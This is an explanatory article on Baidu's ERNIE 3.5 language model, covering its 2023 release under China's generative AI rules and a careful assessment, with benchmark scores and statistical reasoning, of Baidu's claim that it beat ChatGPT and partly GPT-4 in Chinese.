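# ERNIE 3.5: Baidu's 2023 language model and the claim that it beat ChatGPT

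## What ERNIE 3.5 was and how it reached the public

The Chinese internet company Baidu released ERNIE 3.5 in mid-2023. It is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. In June, Baidu said the model beat ChatGPT in general ability and beat GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, on some tests in Chinese. ERNIE 3.5 powered ERNIE Bot (Wenxin Yiyan in Chinese), Baidu's rival to ChatGPT, when the chatbot opened to the Chinese public on 31 August 2023. Newer models, including several of Baidu's own, have long since overtaken ERNIE 3.5, but it is still an open question whether the claim that it beat ChatGPT was true when Baidu made it.

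### Baidu, its models and the March launch

Baidu was founded in 2000 and is best known for its search engine. Online advertising brought in about three fifths of its revenue in the second quarter of 2023, and its main app had 677 million monthly users that June, according to its quarterly results (Baidu, 2023). Robin Li, a co-founder, is its chief executive.

Baidu has developed ERNIE models since 2019. The name stands for Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration, and Baidu has always advertised the "knowledge" part. In *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), Yu Sun and colleagues at Baidu objected that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learn from plain text alone. They trained theirs on both text and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things (Beijing, capital of, China). They also combined two kinds of network. An auto-regressive network predicts each word from the words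 before it, which suits writing. An auto-encoding network recovers hidden words from the text on both sides, which suits tasks like sorting documents or matching a question to a passage.

ERNIE 3.0 and ERNIE 3.5 are language models, and ERNIE Bot is Baidu's chatbot. Press reports from 2023 often confuse the chatbot with the model it runs on. Baidu has changed that model several times, so a review of ERNIE Bot from March 2023 applies to a different model from the one the public could use in August.

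Companies build such a model in stages. In pre-training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. The pre-trained model can continue any passage but doesn't reliably answer questions, so engineers fine-tune it by training it further on example questions and good answers. The last stage uses human feedback. People compare answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

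Robin Li unveiled ERNIE Bot, then running on ERNIE 3.0, in Beijing on 16 March 2023, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4. The presentation used only slides and prerecorded material, which showed the bot naming a company, writing a 600-word business newsletter, explaining some economic theory and composing a poem from a Chinese idiom. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% and closed 6.4% down, a loss of about $3 billion in market value (Taylor, 2023, *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*). One fund manager complained that it was "all just PowerPoints". Li said in his speech that the bot was "close to ChatGPT or even ChatGPT-4", but admitted that it was "not perfect yet" and said Baidu was launching it because the market demanded it.

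The fall in the share price is poor evidence of the bot's quality, since investors had not seen it work. The price rose 14% the next day, after analysts at Citigroup and Bank of America tried the bot and reviewed it favourably. ERNIE Bot stayed in invitation-only testing for the next five and a half months, and Baidu changed the model during that time.

### What Baidu disclosed about ERNIE 3.5

Baidu dates the launch of ERNIE 3.5 to May 2023 but announced the model publicly in late June. Both dates could be right if the model entered the invited test some weeks before Baidu publicised it. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* quoted Haifeng Wang, the chief technology officer, on "broad enhancements in efficacy, functionality, and performance" since ERNIE 3.0. Wang said the gains were already visible in creative writing, question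 answering, reasoning and code. Baidu also said the new model ran far faster than the March version.

On how Baidu achieved this, The Decoder's *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5* relayed a list of methods, most of them variations on the stages described above:

- "Multi-type multi-stage supervised fine-tuning" is fine-tuning on several kinds of example in several rounds.
- A multi-stage reward system replaces a single round of scoring with layers of it. One layer might judge whether an answer is correct and another whether it is pleasant to read, though that division is a guess.
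- A mixture of loss functions steers the training. A loss function turns the model's errors into a number that training then drives down. Engineers who use several usually add them together with weights.
- "Double-flywheel model optimization" is the least clear. In the technology business a flywheel is a loop in which people use a product, their use yields data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more people.

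The Decoder reported that the double flywheel was promised to make the model steadily more efficient, but didn't explain how, so it is unclear what the two wheels are. One could plausibly be user feedback. When the chatbot opened in August, TechNode (2023) reported that Robin Li expected feedback from hundreds of millions of internet users to improve the underlying model.

None of these methods was unusual. OpenAI had described fine-tuning on examples and training against a reward model well before 2023. Baidu didn't report how much each method contributed, so outsiders can't tell which ones helped, or whether any helped much.

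"Knowledge snippet enhancement" is more distinctive, and it makes use of what a search company already owns. It is a form of retrieval: the system looks things up and hands the results to the model before the model answers. Suppose a user asks how much higher Mount Hua is than Mount Tai, and whether the cable car on Mount Hua is running this week. (The example is invented, and so is the split between the two sources in step 2.)

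1. The system breaks the query into the pieces of knowledge that an answer needs. Here they are the height of Mount Hua, the height of Mount Tai and the current state of the cable car.
2. It looks up each piece. The heights hardly change, so Baidu's knowledge graph can supply them. The cable car calls for a search engine.
3. It writes the findings into a longer prompt, the text that the model actually receives. Beside the user's question there now stand two figures, about 2,155 and 1,533 metres, and this week's notice from the cable car's operator.
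4. The model composes its answer from that prompt. It still has to subtract one height from the other (about 620 metres) and put the notice into plain words.

This lets the model use facts it may not have stored, such as the heights, or could not have stored, such as this week's notice. But an outdated or false search result also goes into the prompt. Baidu said that the technique brought "remarkable task improvements", but The Decoder's report contains no comparison of the model with and without it. The technique also makes it harder to compare chatbots, because a factual question put to ERNIE Bot tests Baidu's search engine and knowledge graph along with the language model, and a good answer doesn't show which of them produced it.

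Baidu also added plug-ins, separate tools the chatbot can use. The first were Baidu Search, for current information, and ChatFile, which summarises long documents and drafts questions and answers from them. By late August, plug-ins could also analyse data with charts, convert text to video, and support conversations that include images, according to TMTPost's Li (2023), in *Baidu Posts Q2 Earnings Beat with 43% Growth*.

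Baidu did not publish the size of ERNIE 3.5 or describe its training data. An independent tracker of language models by the writer Alan D. Thompson, which includes models from 2024, lists the technical paper for ERNIE 3.5 as still to be announced. Thompson's entire description of the model is "Retrieval capability only", which suggests that retrieval was the only real novelty. No test supports that description, and it does not fit easily with Baidu's account of new rounds of fine-tuning. Without a paper, nobody outside the company can settle the question.

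Some descriptions fill the gap with figures from ERNIE 3.0, but those figures don't apply to ERNIE 3.5. The model in the 2021 paper had 10 billion parameters and was trained on four terabytes of text and knowledge-graph data. ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a larger version that Baidu trained later that year, had 260 billion. Thompson traces the March chatbot to Titan and to Plato-XL, a dialogue model with 11 billion parameters, but lists the chatbot's own size as undisclosed.

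### The Interim Measures

Robin Li told analysts in August that Baidu was still waiting for regulatory approval to open its working chatbot to the public, though the government had grown more supportive of the technology.

Seven government bodies issued these rules, the Interim Measures, on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The official Chinese text from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), records that the agency approved them internally on 23 May, only about six weeks after it released a draft for comment.

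The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cited here in English translation, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", guard against discrimination and make their output more accurate. It also forbids content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources, and the use of personal information to have consent or some other legal basis. Article 9 makes providers responsible for output as producers of online content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, remove it, correct the model by further training and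 report the matter. ERNIE Bot refused many political questions, which is unsurprising given these duties.

Article 17 controls entry to the market. It requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. That description is broad enough to cover a general chatbot. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, called the assessment and the filing the core regulatory requirements for such products. They also reported that on 31 July a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

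English-language reports, such as TechNode's, usually refer to a "licence" or "approval". Article 17 refers to assessment and filing, and Article 23 requires a permit only where another law already does. In practice, the filing worked as an approval, because a company couldn't open its service until the filing had passed. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a later guide for local companies, distinguishes two kinds of filing. An algorithm filing is a registration under older rules on recommendation algorithms, and a company may submit it up to ten working days after its service starts. A large-model filing is for putting a generative service online. The local internet office passes it to the national regulator, which publishes a list of the services that pass.

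Article 19 of the Measures also requires providers to tell inspectors, on request, where their training data came from, what labelling rules they used and how their algorithms work. The inspectors must keep this information secret. Regulators could therefore ask for details of ERNIE 3.5 that the public, including outside researchers, never had.

### 31 August 2023

Approval came sixteen days after the Measures took effect. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) reported that Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8% on the news. Anyone in China could now download the app or use the website, according to Caixin's *Baidu Opens AI-Powered ERNIE Bot to Public* (2023). China blocks ChatGPT, as DW's *China* noted, so most of the new users could not easily check Baidu's comparison.

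Accounts of that day differ on whether Baidu was the first company to open or one of three, eight or eleven, mostly because their counts cover different things.

Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and Fan's (2023) *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* list the same eight organisations in the first batch to pass the filing. Five were in Beijing (Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Baichuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences) and three were in Shanghai (SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory). The figure of eleven comes from adding Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, which local media described as getting ready to launch. Dong, a reporter for TechNode, listed these three separately from the eight.

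Yicai Global carried a note from the brokerage Zheshang Securities saying that eight services had passed the filing and three had opened to the public. The number of open services depends on who was counting and when, since a separate Yicai Global report on 31 August listed four developers that were already taking registrations: Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu and Baichuan.

Baidu described itself as first, and some outlets repeated this as fact. ABS-CBN's *China's Baidu rolls out ChatGPT rival to public* called ERNIE Bot the first domestic AI app fully available to the public in China. Baidu may well have been first by some hours, but Baichuan opened on the same day. It is safest to say that Baidu was among the first eight to gain approval and among the first few of those to open, with a fair claim to have opened first.

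### Users and successors

According to Baidu figures reported in Pandaily's *Baidu ERNIE Bot Answers 33.42 Million Questions on the 1st Opening Day*, the number of daily users passed one million within 19 hours of the app's release. Dong noted that the app topped the free chart in Apple's Chinese app store within 12 hours of the announcement.

Baidu later announced more than 100 million users in December 2023, 200 million in April 2024 and 300 million in June 2024. These are cumulative totals since launch, so they don't show how many people kept using the service. By early 2025, ByteDance's Doubao and the chatbot from the start-up DeepSeek had become more popular than Baidu's. Robin Li indirectly acknowledged the pressure when he cited the wide adoption of DeepSeek's freely downloadable models as a reason for Baidu to release its next model the same way.

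Baidu released ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023 and kept ERNIE 3.5 as the chatbot's free option. ERNIE 4.5 followed in March 2025. When Baidu made that family available for download in the middle of the year, it stated the models' sizes, which went up to 424 billion parameters, TechNode (2025) reported. ERNIE 5.0, which handles text, images, audio and video, came out in November 2025, according to VentureBeat (2025). This time there was also a paper, *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026). Baidu added ERNIE 5.1 in April 2026 and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Decoder reported. By November, it had also released ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

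## Baidu's case for beating ChatGPT, and the case for doubt

On 27 June 2023, Baidu announced that ERNIE 3.5 had surpassed "ChatGPT (3.5) in comprehensive ability scores" and had beaten GPT-4 in "several Chinese language capabilities", according to a Baidu blog post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The first claim is of a general lead over ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in this comparison, as Bloomberg Law's *Baidu Claims Its Ernie Bot Now Beats ChatGPT on Key Measures* (2023) made clear. The second claim is narrower, covering only some abilities in Chinese. Baidu did not claim that ERNIE 3.5 was better than GPT-4 overall, though some headlines gave that impression.

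The claim was bold even with those limits. Robin Li had suggested in a late-March interview that ERNIE Bot was "two months behind" ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post.

Baidu's evidence was a test by China Science Daily, a state newspaper. The newspaper used three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. It ran them few-shot, meaning the prompt included a few solved examples before each question. Reuters (Ye, 2023) asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate reply.

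### The three benchmarks

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, contains 8,062 questions from university entrance and professional exams, sorted into 20 tasks. The Chinese exams include the gaokao (the college entrance exam, with about 12 million candidates a year), the lawyers' qualification and the civil service exam. The English ones include the SAT, the American law school admission test and high-school mathematics competitions. The researchers dropped every question that needs a human marker, including essays. A typical item is a reading passage with a multiple-choice question, or a gaokao mathematics problem with a blank for the answer.

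C-Eval is entirely multiple-choice and almost entirely in Chinese. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023), a team from the University of Edinburgh and three universities in China and Hong Kong, first posted it on 15 May 2023, six weeks before Baidu's announcement. It has 13,948 questions in 52 subjects, from middle-school geography to the exams for tax accountants and physicians. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Some questions test only recall, while others require calculation. In one chemistry question, the model has to find the ratio in which to mix a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 to get pH 11. It must convert the pH values into concentrations and solve an equation to get the answer, 9:1.

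MMLU, the oldest of the three, is also multiple-choice, and it is in English. Researchers at several American universities made it. It covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law, according to *ExplainCPE* (2023), a paper that introduced a benchmark based on the Chinese pharmacists' exam.

### The scores

The AGIEval and C-Eval figures come from Ogundare's *Baidu Says Ernie 3.5 Outdid ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Key Metrics*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Coinspeaker. The article is a second-hand account with at least one error (it lists 53 subjects for C-Eval), so its figures are worth comparing with those the benchmarks' makers got for OpenAI's models, also in few-shot tests.

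| Benchmark and tester | ERNIE 3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGIEval, China Science Daily | 64.37 | 40.27 | 56.96 |
| AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues, all tasks | not tested | 44.4 | 59.2 |
| AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues, Chinese exams | not tested | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| C-Eval, China Science Daily | 71.93 | 51.70 | 68.57 |
| C-Eval, Huang and colleagues | not tested | 54.4 | 68.7 |

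According to the newspaper's figures, ERNIE 3.5 led ChatGPT by 24.10 points on AGIEval and 20.23 on C-Eval, and led GPT-4 by 7.41 and 3.36. By March 2025, Baidu's later model ERNIE X1 had reached 88.6 on C-Eval, according to 古 (2025) in *文心大模型X1代码、数学、推理能力超越最新版DeepSeek V3!即将上线千帆大模型平台*.

Ogundare gave the AGIEval scores without naming a language, but they probably cover only the Chinese exams, because they put ERNIE 3.5 first. IBTimes UK's *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests* reported that ERNIE 3.5 beat both ChatGPT and GPT-4 on AGIEval in Chinese. In English, it beat ChatGPT but lost to GPT-4.

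The rivals' scores also fit the reading that the newspaper's figures cover only the Chinese exams. Zhong and colleagues didn't publish an average for those exams alone, so the table gives the plain average of each rival's scores on the 12 tasks from them. (One of the 12 is the gaokao's English paper, so even this part isn't all in Chinese.) GPT-4's average on these tasks is within 0.2 points of the newspaper's figure, while its average over the whole benchmark is more than two points away. ChatGPT's figure is also closer to its Chinese average, though not very close. Weighting questions equally instead of tasks gives GPT-4 about 53 on either version, which is a worse fit. This doesn't prove that the figures cover only the Chinese exams, but it is a reason not to treat 64.37 as ERNIE 3.5's score on AGIEval as a whole.

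On C-Eval, the newspaper's score for GPT-4 is almost identical to the one in the original paper, but its score for ChatGPT is 2.7 points lower than the paper's. Its ChatGPT score on the Chinese part of AGIEval is lower by about the same amount. The reason is unclear, but it may be the interface. Zhong and colleagues found that ChatGPT had trouble following the pattern of solved examples through its chat interface, so they switched to one that continues a text. A tester who kept to the chat interface might well get lower scores. The difference is small compared with ERNIE 3.5's lead over ChatGPT, which was about 21 points on AGIEval and about 17.5 on C-Eval even against the higher scores from the two papers.

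ERNIE 3.5 scored below both ChatGPT and GPT-4 on MMLU. IBTimes UK, the Daily Caller News Foundation and Fudzilla (2023) all reported this result, but none gave the scores. Baidu's claim to beat GPT-4 was about Chinese, so the MMLU result doesn't contradict it, but the result is harder to reconcile with Baidu's claim that ERNIE 3.5 led ChatGPT in "comprehensive" ability.

If "comprehensive" means an average over the three benchmarks, the claim is almost certainly true. ERNIE 3.5 led ChatGPT by a combined 44 points on the two benchmarks other than MMLU, so it would have had to lose MMLU by more than 44 points to fall behind on the average. Its combined lead over GPT-4 was only 10.8 points, and it could quite possibly have lost MMLU by that much. But "comprehensive" could also mean better across the board, and the newspaper's own results show that ERNIE 3.5 was not.

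### Is a lead of 3.36 points real?

ERNIE 3.5's lead over GPT-4 on C-Eval is narrow enough that it might be luck. A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. The standard error measures this variation and is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

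C-Eval's test set has 12,342 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.40 points for ERNIE 3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.58 points. The lead is nearly six times that, so luck with the questions can't explain it.

This assumes that the newspaper used the test set. Huang and colleagues keep the test answers private, so anyone who wants a score must submit a model's answers to their website. They published the answers to a smaller validation set of 1,346 questions, which the newspaper could have marked itself. With so few questions, the standard error of the difference rises to about 1.76 points and the usual 95% margin to about 3.45, slightly more than the lead. The real margin is probably smaller, because this calculation treats the two scores as independent even though both models answered the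 same questions. The rivals' scores don't show which set the newspaper used, since GPT-4's is closer to its test-set result in the paper and ChatGPT's is closer to its validation result.

How the tester asks the questions can also change a score by several points. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 scored 66.4 with no solved examples and 68.7 with five. ChatGPT scored 54.4 with five examples, but 50.0 when it also had to write out its reasoning before answering. Differences like these are about as large as ERNIE 3.5's lead over GPT-4 on C-Eval, but much too small to explain its lead over ChatGPT.

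### Objections to the test

China Science Daily is state-owned, and a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2023) noted that Baidu benefits from "clear government endorsement" of the technology. The newspaper might therefore prefer a Chinese model to win. It is also unclear what part Baidu played in the test, such as whether its staff ran the model or chose the version.

On the other hand, the newspaper used other people's benchmarks, its scores for OpenAI's models are close to the published ones, and it reported ERNIE 3.5's losses in English. The Xinhua Institute, a state-linked think tank, ranked ERNIE Bot first among Chinese chatbots but behind ChatGPT, the South China Morning Post reported. Baidu seems to have been more selective than the newspaper. When Ye, Bloomberg Law and the South China Morning Post described Baidu's statement, they named AGIEval and C-Eval, the two benchmarks on which ERNIE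 3.5 did well, but not MMLU.

This supports the newspaper's figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4 reasonably well. It gives less support to ERNIE 3.5's score, the most important figure, because hardly anyone else could check it at the time. Huang and colleagues left Baidu's chatbot out of their paper because they were "not authorized to evaluate and publicize" its results. They invited developers to submit their own.

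Press reports described the test as few-shot but left out the number of examples, the wording of the prompts and the versions of the models. The version matters because Baidu was still changing the chatbot. According to Silicon UK's *Baidu Says Ernie AI Beats ChatGPT In Key Metrics*, ERNIE Bot 2.1.0, with better mathematics and creative writing, dated from 21 June, six days before the announcement.

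A bigger unknown is whether ERNIE 3.5 could use retrieval, including web search, during the test. Many exam questions are online along with their answers, so a model with search would be sitting an open-book exam while its rivals sat a closed-book one. Baidu could fairly reply that its users got the search engine too. But that would be an argument for the chatbot, and Baidu's claim was about the model. There is some weak evidence that search wasn't decisive: it should have helped on MMLU as well, and ERNIE 3.5 lost there. (A Chinese search engine might of course be less useful for questions in English.)

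ERNIE 3.5 may also have seen exam questions in training, in which case it may have answered some from memory. The risk is greater for AGIEval than for C-Eval, because AGIEval uses real past papers and took its gaokao questions from public websites. Huang and colleagues criticised this practice and tried to avoid it in C-Eval. They took most of their questions from mock exams and small local exams, mainly from PDF and Word files that are harder to collect automatically. By Baidu's account, ERNIE 3.5 launched in May, the same month C-Eval appeared, so there was little time to train on C-Eval itself, although the mock exams behind it had been online for longer.

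ERNIE 3.5 led GPT-4 by 7.41 points on the exposed benchmark and 3.36 on the better-protected one. One would expect this if ERNIE had memorized some of the questions, but the benchmarks also differ in subjects and difficulty, so it's only a hint. Baidu's best reply is that every company trains on text from the web. When Zhong and colleagues gave OpenAI's models some SAT English questions without their passages, GPT-4 still got 63.6% right and ChatGPT 53.9%. Perhaps some answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions, or perhaps those exams were in OpenAI's training data. But a Chinese company probably collects more Chinese exam papers than an American one, so ERNIE may still have benefited more.

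Another objection is that people ask a chatbot for a letter or an explanation, not for answers to multiple-choice questions, and they rarely supply solved examples first. Haifeng Wang had named creative writing and code among ERNIE 3.5's improvements, but none of the three benchmarks requires an essay or a program. Zeng, Xue and colleagues saw this gap, and in August 2023 their paper *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models* introduced a benchmark that automatically scores written answers in subjects from science to accountancy.

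Huang and colleagues defended multiple choice because it gives a clear score and because they considered it a "simple but good proxy" for advanced abilities that further training can turn to other uses. They also argued that models may seem alike in casual conversation and differ mainly on hard tasks. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare knowledge and reasoning, but their own results show a weakness of the few-shot format. Several instruction-tuned models did worse with solved examples than without them. GLM-130B, a Chinese model from Tsinghua University, fell from 44.0 without examples to 40.3 with them. A few-shot score can therefore understate or overstate how well a model does when someone asks it a question without giving examples.

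Finally, both of ERNIE 3.5's leads over GPT-4 came from Chinese exams. C-Eval includes tests on Mao Zedong Thought, Chinese law and the tour guides' qualification, and a company that trains on a lot of Chinese text has an obvious advantage there. That advantage is a strength for ERNIE Bot's users. Huang and colleagues argued that a model for use in China should know Chinese history, culture and law, and that English benchmarks are similarly biased towards the countries that produce them. Baidu had also limited its claim about GPT-4 to Chinese.

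A high average on Chinese exams can hide weak reasoning. When neither model was given examples, GLM-130B trailed ChatGPT by only 1.1 points in the humanities and 2.2 in social science, but by 12.3 in science, technology and mathematics. Huang and colleagues made a harder subset of C-Eval from eight subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where GPT-4 scored 54.9 with five examples and ChatGPT 41.4. ERNIE 3.5's score on that subset would be a much better measure of its reasoning than its overall score of 71.93, but press reports gave no breakdown by subject.

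### What outsiders could check

Outside tests can't settle some of these doubts. Only Baidu knows which exam papers were in the training data, and only Baidu and the newspaper know whether search was switched on.

Other testers could check whether the lead over ChatGPT holds with new questions and free-text answers. Based on the newspaper's results, ERNIE 3.5 should win clearly in Chinese, and a tie or a loss there would mean that the exams had overstated its ability. The lead over GPT-4 is less secure because it depends on a few points in one language. If it reflects more than the choice of exams and settings, it should show up again in other people's Chinese tests. Testers could also test mathematics and reasoning separately from Chinese knowledge. Anyone in China could put such questions to ERNIE Bot from 31 August, though by then Baidu had had two more months to change the model.

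## What other testers and users found

Over the following year, other researchers tested Baidu's models with new questions, and several asked for written answers. ERNIE usually scored higher than ChatGPT in Chinese, but its lead ranged from almost nothing to 30 percentage points, and web search probably explains much of the largest lead. Many testers identified the system only as "ERNIE Bot", so the test date is often the best clue to which model they used.

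### Written answers

The closest check on Baidu's claim came in November 2023, when *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 models on 683 questions in Chinese. The paper identifies Baidu's model as erniebot-3.5. The questions came from users of an online chat service and from researchers, and most call for a written answer, such as a speech, advice or a worked solution.

GPT-4 marked the answers. For each one, it received the question, the model's answer and a reference answer. It commented on qualities such as correctness and clarity, then gave a mark from 1 to 10, with the reference answer set at 8. The overall score is the average of a reasoning score (mathematics and logic) and a language score (the other six categories).

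| Category (number of questions) | ERNIE 3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (112) | 5.03 | 5.68 | 7.56 |
| Logical reasoning (92) | 5.27 | 5.02 | 7.37 |
| Basic language tasks (68) | 6.62 | 6.71 | 7.81 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding (58) | 7.60 | 5.81 | 6.93 |
| Open-ended questions (38) | 7.26 | 7.29 | 7.42 |
| Writing (75) | 7.56 | 7.03 | 7.93 |
| Role play (116) | 6.83 | 7.28 | 7.51 |
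| Professional knowledge (124) | 6.90 | 6.77 | 7.94 |
| Overall | 6.14 | 6.08 | 7.53 |

ERNIE 3.5 led ChatGPT by 0.06 points, effectively a tie. If the marks for single answers have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points (a guess, but a reasonable one on this scale), the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, more than twice the lead. Each model won four categories. ChatGPT scored higher on reasoning overall, 5.35 to 5.15, because it led in mathematics by more than ERNIE led in logic.

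ERNIE's biggest advantage was on the 58 questions about Chinese characters, idioms, culture and history, where it led ChatGPT by 1.79 points. If those questions are left out and the rest are counted equally, ChatGPT is slightly ahead, by 6.47 to 6.38.

This is far from the lead of more than 20 points out of 100 that China Science Daily reported. One reason may be that ChatGPT was much worse at Chinese exams than at Chinese conversation. 蒋, 李 and 苗 (2024), of the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested 14 models on both in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*. GPT-3.5 came twelfth on school and university questions, with 33% correct, but fifth on general language tasks, where people marked most of the answers. The researchers tested ERNIE 4.0 rather than ERNIE 3.5, but their results suggest that exams in Chinese made ChatGPT look weaker than it was in ordinary use.

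### Can GPT-4 judge its own relatives?

OpenAI made the judge, GPT-4, and two of the models being tested, which raises an obvious concern about bias. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that language models may favour their own output. GPT-4 had also drafted the reference answers, which people then checked and corrected.

The bias could extend to ChatGPT. The Hong Kong researchers 蒋, 李 and 苗 trained a version of GPT-3.5 to pick the better of two answers and used it to compare models on four kinds of task. It ranked GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4 fifth, although people had rated GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 on all four. They suspected that the judge still somewhat favored its own answers.

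On the other hand, the choice of questions probably hurt ChatGPT's score. To make AlignBench harder, Liu and colleagues gave a larger pool of questions to three models and discarded the half with the highest average marks. The three included GPT-3.5 but not ERNIE, so questions that ChatGPT answered well were more likely to be removed. It's unclear which of these effects was larger. Some members of the team also worked at Zhipu AI, whose ChatGLM scored just above ERNIE at 6.24, though the team published the questions and the models' answers for others to check.

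Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with people's marks for eight models and found a correlation of 0.998 between the average scores. GPT-4's marks could therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but the eight ranged from GPT-4 down to small free models and didn't include ERNIE. On single pairs of answers, GPT-4's choice of winner matched people's about 75% of the time, which is too imprecise for a gap of 0.06 to mean much.

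GPT-4's own lead of 1.39 points over ERNIE is harder to attribute to bias. The lead was widest in mathematics, at 2.53 points, where grading against a reference answer is less subjective.

### False statements and the help of search

Baidu's chatbot did best on a test of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, wrote 450 questions in Chinese designed to catch models out. There are two main kinds:

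- Misleading questions contain a trap. One asks what kind of tree grows on the moon, which invites the answer from Chinese legend, an osmanthus. Another asks whether it is all right to wish a grandfather a life of 100 years at his hundredth birthday party.
- Knowledge questions ask for obscure facts, such as which profession's methods a particular Qin dynasty text records (forensic examination).

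The researchers typed the questions into Baidu's website in or before October 2023 and didn't record which version of ERNIE Bot answered them. It was most likely ERNIE 3.5, because Baidu didn't release ERNIE 4.0 until that month. GPT-4 again judged the answers, this time only on whether they contained a hallucination. On a sample of ERNIE Bot's answers, its judgments matched those of human markers 95% of the time. The table gives the percentage of answers judged free of hallucinations.

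| Questions (number) | ERNIE Bot | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading (175) | 70.86 | 66.29 | 76.00 |
| Misleading, harder set (69) | 46.38 | 30.43 | 57.97 |
| Knowledge (206) | 75.73 | 19.42 | 32.04 |
| All (450) | 69.33 | 39.33 | 53.11 |

ERNIE Bot gave passing answers to 73 more questions than GPT-4. It was 90 ahead on the knowledge questions and 17 behind on the misleading ones, so its entire lead came from the knowledge questions. It led ChatGPT by 135 answers, 116 of them on knowledge questions.

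Retrieval is the likely explanation, since the four chatbots that Cheng and colleagues classed as using it passed 68% to 84% of the knowledge questions, while the best model without it passed 58%. Baichuan's chatbot, which also used retrieval, beat ERNIE Bot on these questions with 84%. Retrieval made little difference on misleading questions, presumably because a search for the tree on the moon, for example, returns the legend.

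The selection of questions also exaggerates the gap with ChatGPT. A knowledge question stayed in the set only if ChatGPT and another chat model each got it wrong at least three times out of five. Cheng and colleagues also used ChatGPT to select the harder misleading questions. They selected the 175 ordinary misleading questions with a different model, GLM-130B, so those questions give the fairest comparison. ERNIE Bot passed on 124 of them and ChatGPT on 116, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

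ERNIE Bot was still far more reliable than ChatGPT on questions about a Qin dynasty text, probably in large part because of the search engine behind it.

*CS-Bench* (Song, Diao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the model by itself. Its questions cover computer science, from data structures to operating systems, and web search was switched off for every model that had it. The paper lists ERNIE-3.5 by name. On the Chinese version, ERNIE-3.5 scored 66.77, compared with 53.33 for GPT-3.5 and 68.78 for GPT-4.

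That lead of 13.4 points over ChatGPT is the best outside evidence for Baidu's claim, because it answers three of the objections to the newspaper's test. ERNIE 3.5 couldn't look anything up. It was also less likely to have memorized the questions, since more than 70% of them came from material that wasn't directly available online. And its lead didn't depend on multiple choice: it was 17.0 points on multiple-choice questions, 13.4 on filling in blanks and 14.8 on open-ended questions. (GPT-4 graded the last two kinds, and on the open-ended ones it gave ERNIE 3.5 a slightly higher score than GPT-4 itself.)

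CS-Bench covers only one subject, however, and the test took place in 2024. Song and colleagues didn't say which release of ERNIE 3.5 they used, and Baidu may have improved the model since the previous summer. In reasoning, ERNIE 3.5 was slightly behind ChatGPT on AlignBench but led by 60.63 to 42.96 on CS-Bench's reasoning questions. Updates could also explain this difference, or exercises from computing courses may be closer to exam questions, on which ERNIE had always done well.

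### The comparison with GPT-4

Baidu's second claim, that ERNIE 3.5 beat GPT-4 on some abilities in Chinese, holds up fairly well. On AlignBench's questions about Chinese language and culture, ERNIE 3.5 scored 7.60, GPT-4 scored 6.93, and the newer November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 7.33. Any bias in the judge should have worked against ERNIE.

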